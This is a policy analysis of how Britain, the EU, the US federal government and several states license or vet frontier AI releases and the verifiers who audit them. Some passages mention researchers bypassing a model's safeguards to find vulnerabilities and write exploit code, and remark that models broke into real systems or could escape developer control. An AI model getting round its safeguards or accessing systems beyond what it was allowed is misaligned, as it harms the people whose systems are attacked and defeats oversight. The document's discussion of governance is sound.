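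None of the three starts with enough experts. Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities. Contractors can fill some of the gap, but he argues that the authority will eventually need its own technical staff and enough computing power to run experiments. Otherwise it would have to rely on the judgement of the companies it is supposed to check.

A new agency could be the most independent, but its heads may not be well protected from dismissal by the President. Congress has traditionally given the heads of some commissions that protection, but the Supreme Court has weakened it in recent years. The history of nuclear power is still a reason to separate licensing an industry from promoting it. The Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because the two jobs conflicted.

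Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality. Mark and Scher warn that creating an agency could take years, which favours the Commerce Department as a starting point. The FRONTIER Act would also put its narrower scheme, for licensing verifiers, in Commerce. Congress could start a model-licensing office there and move it out later, although departments rarely give up powers willingly.

### Britain can test models but cannot demand them

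British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a licensing law would face fewer constitutional risks in Britain than in the United States, but Parliament has not passed one. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists and that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

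The institute still depends on voluntary cooperation. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November, this does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents. It also does not ensure that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

Three of the ten gaps the committee identified correspond closely to parts of a licence. The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model, developers do not have to supply evidence of safety before release, and nobody can restrict or halt deployment. Filling all three gaps would let an authority test models, judge safety evidence and stop a release, but it would not create a licence unless the law also made developers wait for permission.

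The committee recommended a broader programme than licensing. It suggested that Britain may need five approaches together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

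It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The duty to prevent harm would reach developers most directly. But under an ordinary duty like this, a developer decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release, and a regulator or court may disagree later.

The government has meanwhile sought narrower powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services and their technology suppliers. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber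 incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act, would follow consultation with industry.

A critic, Elle Smith, reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and sanction them if they refused. The bill could cover a foreign developer as a "critical supplier" if, say, an energy company used its model. If the same approach covered hospitals, Britain could supervise the developer of the model underlying Eastmere's chatbot, even though the hospital bought the chatbot from Tarnside.

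These accounts differ about how far the clause reaches, but neither describes a duty to get approval before releasing a model. On Elle Smith's reading, the clause would fill much of the gap in access and testing, but developers could still release models without prior approval. The bill was still before Parliament on 24 November, when the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

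Elle Smith also objects that the government introduced such a wide power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament very little time to examine it. The complaint is fair, particularly if secondary legislation will settle most details. American agencies must publish their plans and answer objections when they make rules, though that process may be too slow for AI.

She also worries that foreign developers will keep their models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Neither the UK nor the EU required a licence for those releases, so developers evidently had other reasons, and the figures don't measure how many more releases a licence requirement would delay or prevent.

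### What the EU AI Office can do before release

The European Union has gone further than Britain but has not created a licence. Under its AI Act, which is in force, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning the potential for serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished.

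A developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and protect it against theft. The developer must also keep technical documents that the AI Office can request. The Office can ask for more information and, in some circumstances, conduct its own evaluation of a model. It is less clear how far the Office can use these powers before a model is released, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

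The AI Office cannot make a developer wait for its approval before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The developer does not need a certificate from the Office, and notifying the Commission does not start a compulsory waiting period. If Aldwick notified the Commission in March, it could lawfully release its model in April without any decision from the Office, provided it had met its other duties. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies mainly after release, when European businesses may already depend on it.

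## How the United States came to approve model releases in 2026

No American statute requires a licence to release a frontier model, but in the summer of 2026 federal officials decided when the public could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They relied on a voluntary review scheme, a letter under export law and an informal request.

### Executive Order 14409

The immediate cause was Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That skill can help defenders repair a bank's systems or help attackers break into them. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

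On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows the government up to 30 days to review a model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a classified process for testing a model's cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) develop it together. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only an advisory role. Because the benchmark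 tests only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The framework is voluntary. If Aldwick, the largest of the invented developers in earlier sections, took part, it would go through these steps:

1. Aldwick asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, Aldwick gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
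3. Aldwick and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release as people often say, and that the order sets no date for public release. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' privileged access may last. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a few trusted partners indefinitely.

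The order's well-known disclaimer provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing requirement, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order therefore did not rule out using export controls to restrict a model, and the Commerce Department used them to do so ten days later.

### The letter that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

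The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to notify a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public comments that normally precede a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China.

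Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, "foreign person" covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and organisations not incorporated in the United States.

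Although the letter did not bar Americans, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Commerce cited two legal provisions. The first, a regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

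The regulation is a poor fit for the letter, which covered Canadian accountants as well as Chinese intelligence officers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

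Foreign laboratories can use access to the models to distil them, and Commerce could reply that this makes access an export. The Harvard Law Review essay gives a good reason to doubt that argument. Software engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He called the government's legal position plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter weakens his argument because it restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers.

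One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with little to decide.

### What the government had found

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

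David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's side. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that revealed minor, previously known flaws. When Anthropic later tested the examples on other models, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

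Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but its evidence is specific enough for others to check. If Anthropic is right, the Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable gave attackers anything new. That would not prove Fable was safe, since somebody could still have found a more powerful bypass. Anthropic accepts that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so a standard that required withdrawal after any successful bypass would take most models off the market.

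### How the models came back

On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and let foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic work with it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos therefore came back before Fable, although it had weaker safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government could choose Mythos's users but not Fable's.

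That same day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

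Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it released current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

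Anthropic also trained a new filter with the government's involvement. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too. Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help the officials test them.

These promises closely resemble licence conditions. But ordinary licence conditions come from rules that also apply to competitors, whereas Anthropic made these commitments while its best products were offline. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is awkward because the administration had disclaimed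 licensing four weeks earlier.

### A secret framework and a public accord

By late July the government was close to finishing the framework that the order called for. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and even whether the scheme was truly voluntary were still unclear. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

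It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed some of what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent and had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

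The administration has been much more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord's implementation. ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of his deputies. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should arrive around the end of January 2027.

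The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced several after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The list names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models |
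| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible aim, since models broke into real systems during the year.

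None of these commitments requires anyone's approval before a release. Stan points out that auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next morning. The deadlines also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor. Under the pending FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government would license the verifiers and receive their reports directly.

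Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord is probably better than having no outside audits, but it mostly concerns how companies monitor their models, whereas the unpublished framework concerns who gets a model before the public does.

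### Was this licensing?

The two companies were in different positions on the basic test of a licence, which is whether going ahead without permission breaks the law.

Between 12 and 30 June, assuming the letter was valid, Anthropic legally needed a licence for foreign access to Fable. Letting a customer in Toronto use the model without one would have risked penalties under export law. The requirement was unusual mainly because it came after the release and applied to one company.

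OpenAI apparently received only a request, and it could probably have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any law. But refusing would have carried an obvious risk, because the government had just imposed controls after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of OpenAI's position.

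It is harder to say whether this became a permanent system. The Center for American Progress thinks the clearance of GPT-5.6 formalised the practice of government approval, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from two companies' releases in one summer. The framework's secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how officials have handled models since.

Whatever its name, the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licensing system lawful and predictable.

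Developers and the public cannot look up the standard that a model must meet. The benchmark's questions are reasonably kept secret, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers might learn from them. This doesn't justify withholding the procedure or the criteria for trusted partners. Aldwick may learn some of this in private meetings, but a new competitor without contacts in Washington might not.

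The letter of 12 June cited legal provisions but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern. The company received evidence only verbally. The letter lifting the controls gave more explanation than the one imposing them, although a company needs that explanation most when it is trying to challenge a refusal.

The order limits early access to 30 days but does not require a decision by then. The Brennan Center notes that a developer could seemingly release its model at that point despite official objections, but would have to fear retaliation. Anthropic waited 18 days for the controls to end and OpenAI waited 12 for clearance. Many formal licensing systems would take far longer, but neither company could have known in advance how long it would wait.

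**Appeal.** The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company or its customers can still sue under other laws, as Legion LegalTech did. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a win may come too late to be worth much.

### The administration's case

The best argument for the administration's approach is that it had to act quickly. If a widely available model can help attackers break into a power grid, officials cannot wait years for Congress to design a licensing system, and export controls were available immediately. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis.

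The administration also says its approach protects national security without the burdens of a formal regulator. The framework did not force every developer to wait for a permit, and the June restrictions ended once Anthropic had improved its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. The request to OpenAI also supports the administration's case because it suggests that officials were not just singling out Anthropic.

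A serious weakness of the response was its bluntness. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. With milder powers, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique within a week and suspended Fable only if the company failed. The letter also initially barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, including some who may have been best able to fix the problem.

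### What the critics fear

Critics of the new arrangement have different explanations for why companies cooperate. The Center for American Progress emphasises fear, arguing that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Just Security, discussing the order itself, emphasises self-interest. It argues that large companies help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, so they can strengthen their position while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. It cites a law firm that was already advising companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status. Both explanations are plausible, and a company could easily dislike the delays but welcome the advantage over its competitors.

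The Brennan Center is more worried about competence and outside influence. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. Sacks left his White House post in March but reportedly still helped persuade Trump to delay the order until the review period was shorter. Companies that have donated to Trump or his projects can also take their complaints directly to him.

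These problems make political abuse easier. An official who can delay a model without publishing a reason can do so because the model is dangerous, because its developer has criticised the president, or because a competitor has better connections, and outsiders cannot tell which.

There are grounds for suspicion in Anthropic's case. The company had refused to drop contract limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the administration then designated it a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence the government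 later submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

When the government imposed the export controls in June, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Allies of the administration denied that the earlier dispute had played any part.

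None of this proves that the June letter was retaliation. A company with a large stake in Anthropic's success did report a bypass, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis and the list of open questions, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to letting any president hold this power alone and use it in secret.

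Conner gives some hypothetical examples of what could go wrong. The administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Or it could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release, which would raise the free-speech problems that any licensing law has to avoid. Conner presents no evidence that any of these has happened, but the published rules contain little that would prevent or reveal them.

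Conner, one of the leading critics of the controls, would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic, the company most affected by the controls, took a similar view on the day it switched off its models, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

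The administration could introduce some safeguards without waiting for Congress. It could publish the framework's procedure, its criteria for trusted partners and a list of approved partners, while keeping the cyber tests classified. It could also give a developer written reasons for any restriction, with sensitive details in a classified annex. These steps would make favouritism much easier to detect, though they would not supply the missing legal authority.

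## How private bodies are authorised to verify AI developers

The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but the accord's deadlines don't specify who qualifies. A company could choose a specialist laboratory that has tested dozens of frontier models or an accountancy firm that has tested none. Several legislatures have tried to address this by having a public authority choose the verifiers. Congress has a bill pending, California has a new law that nobody can use yet, and the EU has a system in force that covers other kinds of AI.

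### Applying for a licence under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the very large frontier developers. Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The June draft of that proposal would have required every large frontier developer to hire an IVO, not just the very large ones.

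The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* makes the case for using private firms, describing them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can certainly hire faster and pay more. But a firm loses some of that agility if officials must approve its methods, and the officials still need enough expertise to judge the methods. The June draft would have raised the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its proposed licensing body, from $15 million to $100 million.

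The bill is still pending and has moved little since July. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Suppose the bill passed and an invented firm, Melbury Assurance, wanted to assess Aldwick, the largest of the invented developers. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require Melbury to file a plan with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, covering:

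- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as the technology changed
- any subcontractors it planned to use
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of those subcontractors

The Under Secretary could license Melbury only after finding that Melbury had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

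Independence from the whole industry is a stricter test than independence from Aldwick alone. A firm owned by one of Aldwick's rivals would presumably fail it. But an IVO must be able to take money from the industry, because the customers required to hire one are all very large AI developers. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to set the limits in regulations on conflicts of interest and funding.

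The adequacy test is harder to apply. Melbury's plan must be adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Nobody could pass this test if it were read literally, because an IVO can only recommend changes and no plan can ensure that Aldwick will make them. The Under Secretary would probably have to ask whether the models would reach acceptable levels if developers followed the IVO's advice.

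To count as "acceptable", the safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risks include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaped its developer's control.

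Suppose Aldwick's model would bring $40 billion of benefits but had a 2% chance of causing a cyberattack that did $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model is acceptable even if a cheap safeguard could cut the chance of the attack to 0.1%. Most safety engineers would want the safeguard anyway, but the definition doesn't clearly require it. The definition also requires someone to estimate the model's benefits. A laboratory that is good at testing for biological weapons may not know how to do that, and the obvious source of figures is Aldwick.

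The regulations would have to provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. For example, a panel of virologists could examine Melbury's tests for biological weapons and tell the Under Secretary whether a model could pass them and still be dangerous. The panels would only advise, and the bill leaves their membership to the regulations.

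### How long it would take to license anyone

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing regulations, and would have to use the ordinary public notice and comment process. That deadline looks unrealistic, because the reviews and comment period alone can take longer than 180 days.

Developers would not have to hire an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and Melbury received the first licence on 1 December that year, Aldwick would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an IVO. This spares developers a duty they could not perform, but the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO. The licensing provisions set no deadline for deciding an application.

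Large frontier developers would choose their own auditors for the bill's separate annual audit. These auditors would need experience of working with experts in frontier safety, but not a licence. The auditor would only check whether Aldwick had followed its own safety framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough.

### Subcontractors

Few organisations can test a model for all three of hacking, biological weapons and attempts to escape human control, so the bill would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists.

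Suppose Melbury hires a biology laboratory to test whether Aldwick's model helps people make pathogens. For that work, the laboratory would "stand in the place" of Melbury and take on all of Melbury's duties, including those on staff qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the laboratory's director owned a large stake in Aldwick, the laboratory would probably break the conflict rules, just as Melbury would if its own director did. Melbury would remain fully responsible for the assessment, and its lead assessor would have to sign the report, certifying that it was accurate and left out nothing material.

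Without this rule, a verifier with a clean record could win the licence and then pass the sensitive work to a firm that could not have qualified. Making both responsible gives Melbury a strong reason to check the laboratory's methods. It may also deter university groups, which are some of the best specialists, from accepting a small contract that carries a licensed company's full duties.

The bill does not specify whether the laboratory would need its own licence. The laboratory probably would not, because the bill allows subcontracting to any "organization with specialized expertise", and the Under Secretary would already have reviewed the planned subcontractors as part of Melbury's application.

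### What a licensed IVO could do about a release

With a licence, Melbury could demand timely access to Aldwick's staff, systems and unredacted records. It could also recommend corrections and refer breaches of the verification rules to the Attorney General, but it could not approve or refuse a release.

Suppose Melbury reports on 1 June that Aldwick's safeguards against biological weapons are too weak. Aldwick has until 15 June to describe what it will do. Melbury then has a week to give its opinion on whether those measures are enough, and Aldwick must pass the opinion to the Under Secretary by 1 July. Aldwick could still release a new model on 10 June, because none of these steps requires it to delay a release.

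Aldwick could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to respond. The bill has no equally clear penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Much of Melbury's influence would come from publicity, because Aldwick would have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. Even if Melbury found an imminent catastrophic risk, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model.

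The licence would also protect Melbury from lawsuits. An IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model would be immune from claims over a catastrophe the model caused, except for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue Melbury even for wilful misconduct.

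The immunity has a practical justification, since a verifier with 50 staff could hardly insure itself against a catastrophe that cost billions. But it removes one of the main reasons for a private firm to be careful, so careful verification depends more on the licensing decision and later supervision. The bill's verification rules give developers no similar protection.

### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

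California's scheme originally offered developers protection in court in exchange for submitting to private certification. Almost none of that protection remained by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the scheme on 9 September 2026.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version of the bill. Once amended to cover AI, the bill proposed that the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods. Each applicant would explain how it would deal with risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models that copy themselves out of their developer's control. The designated organisations would certify models and applications, and withdraw certificates from those that fell short.

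The legal effect of a certificate changed as the bill progressed. Suppose Tarnside's chatbot has a certificate when it wrongly tells a patient at Eastmere Hospital to ignore heavy bleeding, and the patient sues Tarnside.

- In the first AI version, the certificate was an affirmative defence. Tarnside could use it to defeat the claim, even if the patient proved everything else.
- In a later version, the certificate created a rebuttable presumption that Tarnside had taken reasonable care. The patient could still win by showing that Tarnside had in fact been careless.
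- In the law as enacted, there is no defence and no presumption. An audit is simply one piece of evidence.

The presumption disappeared when a proposed state commission replaced the Attorney General as the designating authority. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) analysis shows that the commission was in the bill by January 2026 and lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. Later amendments replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency, an existing department.

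The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the agency to set out, by 1 January 2028, how to apply for designation, the criteria for granting it and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their methods. The agency must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are independent of the companies they assess. Designated bodies may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

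This law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". That rule covers any auditor who follows the standard, so an ordinary auditor could apparently give Tarnside the same evidence. A court might also find an audit relevant in the patient's favour, for instance if the auditor had warned Tarnside about bad medical advice and Tarnside had ignored the warning.

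Designation therefore has little legal effect. An IVO can advertise that the state has recognised its expertise, which may attract cautious customers. Other laws could create demand for recognised verifiers. Illinois enacted a law in July that requires annual third-party audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

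### The AI auditor registry

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which covers a wider group of auditors. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so testing that a developer commissions purely out of caution may not count.

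To register, an auditor need only supply its business details, any accreditations, a list of the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of its procedures and the standards it applies. The agency does not have to decide whether the auditor is competent before issuing a registration number, so this is not a licence, even though auditing without registration will be unlawful. The agency can later remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to respond.

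Those rules do bar an auditor from checking its own work or having an interest in the client that would be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on what is being audited. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the client until their part is over. An earlier version of the rules would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that ban was a mistake, because an auditor who hopes for a job next month has much the same incentive to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

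Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules more easily, by following their profession's own standards, which also cover competence. This avoids regulating them twice, but those standards were not written with language models in mind.

The fees could deter small auditors. The agency estimated that the July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) analysis. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. The final law lets the agency charge less than its full costs, which it may need to do so that small auditors can afford to register.

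An IVO that conducts covered audits will need both its designation under SB 813 and, from 2029, a place on the registry.

### Ohio, Minnesota and Virginia

Legislators in three other states introduced very similar bills, which differ in who would issue the licences. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give the job to the state's attorney general, and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) would give it to the commissioner of commerce. The original version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have given it to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which manages the state government's computing.

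All three use the same two tests as the FRONTIER Act: whether the applicant is independent of the industry and whether every element of its plan is adequate. But the FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk for everyone, whereas under these three each applicant would propose its own definition, along with measurable targets. One IVO could therefore accept a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 answers while another allowed it only once in a million, and the state could license both if it found both plans adequate. Competition might produce better methods, but it could also send developers to the more lenient IVO, especially where a certificate protects them in court.

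Each licence would cover only particular risks. If Ohio licensed Melbury to verify cybersecurity but not medical advice, Melbury's approval of Tarnside's chatbot would have no bearing on the patient's lawsuit over the bleeding. This limit is sensible because very few verifiers are competent to assess every risk.

An IVO in Ohio or Minnesota could also change its methods as soon as it notified the state, which would then have six months to reject the change. This supports the claim that private verifiers adapt quickly, but a bad test could be in use for half a year before the state stopped it. After a rejection, the IVO would have 30 days to fix its plan and work out which models needed reassessing.

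Verification would be voluntary in Ohio and Minnesota, and verified developers would receive a presumption against liability. This is broader than California's abandoned presumption of reasonable care, which would not have helped developers much against product liability claims, since some of these succeed even if the manufacturer was careful.

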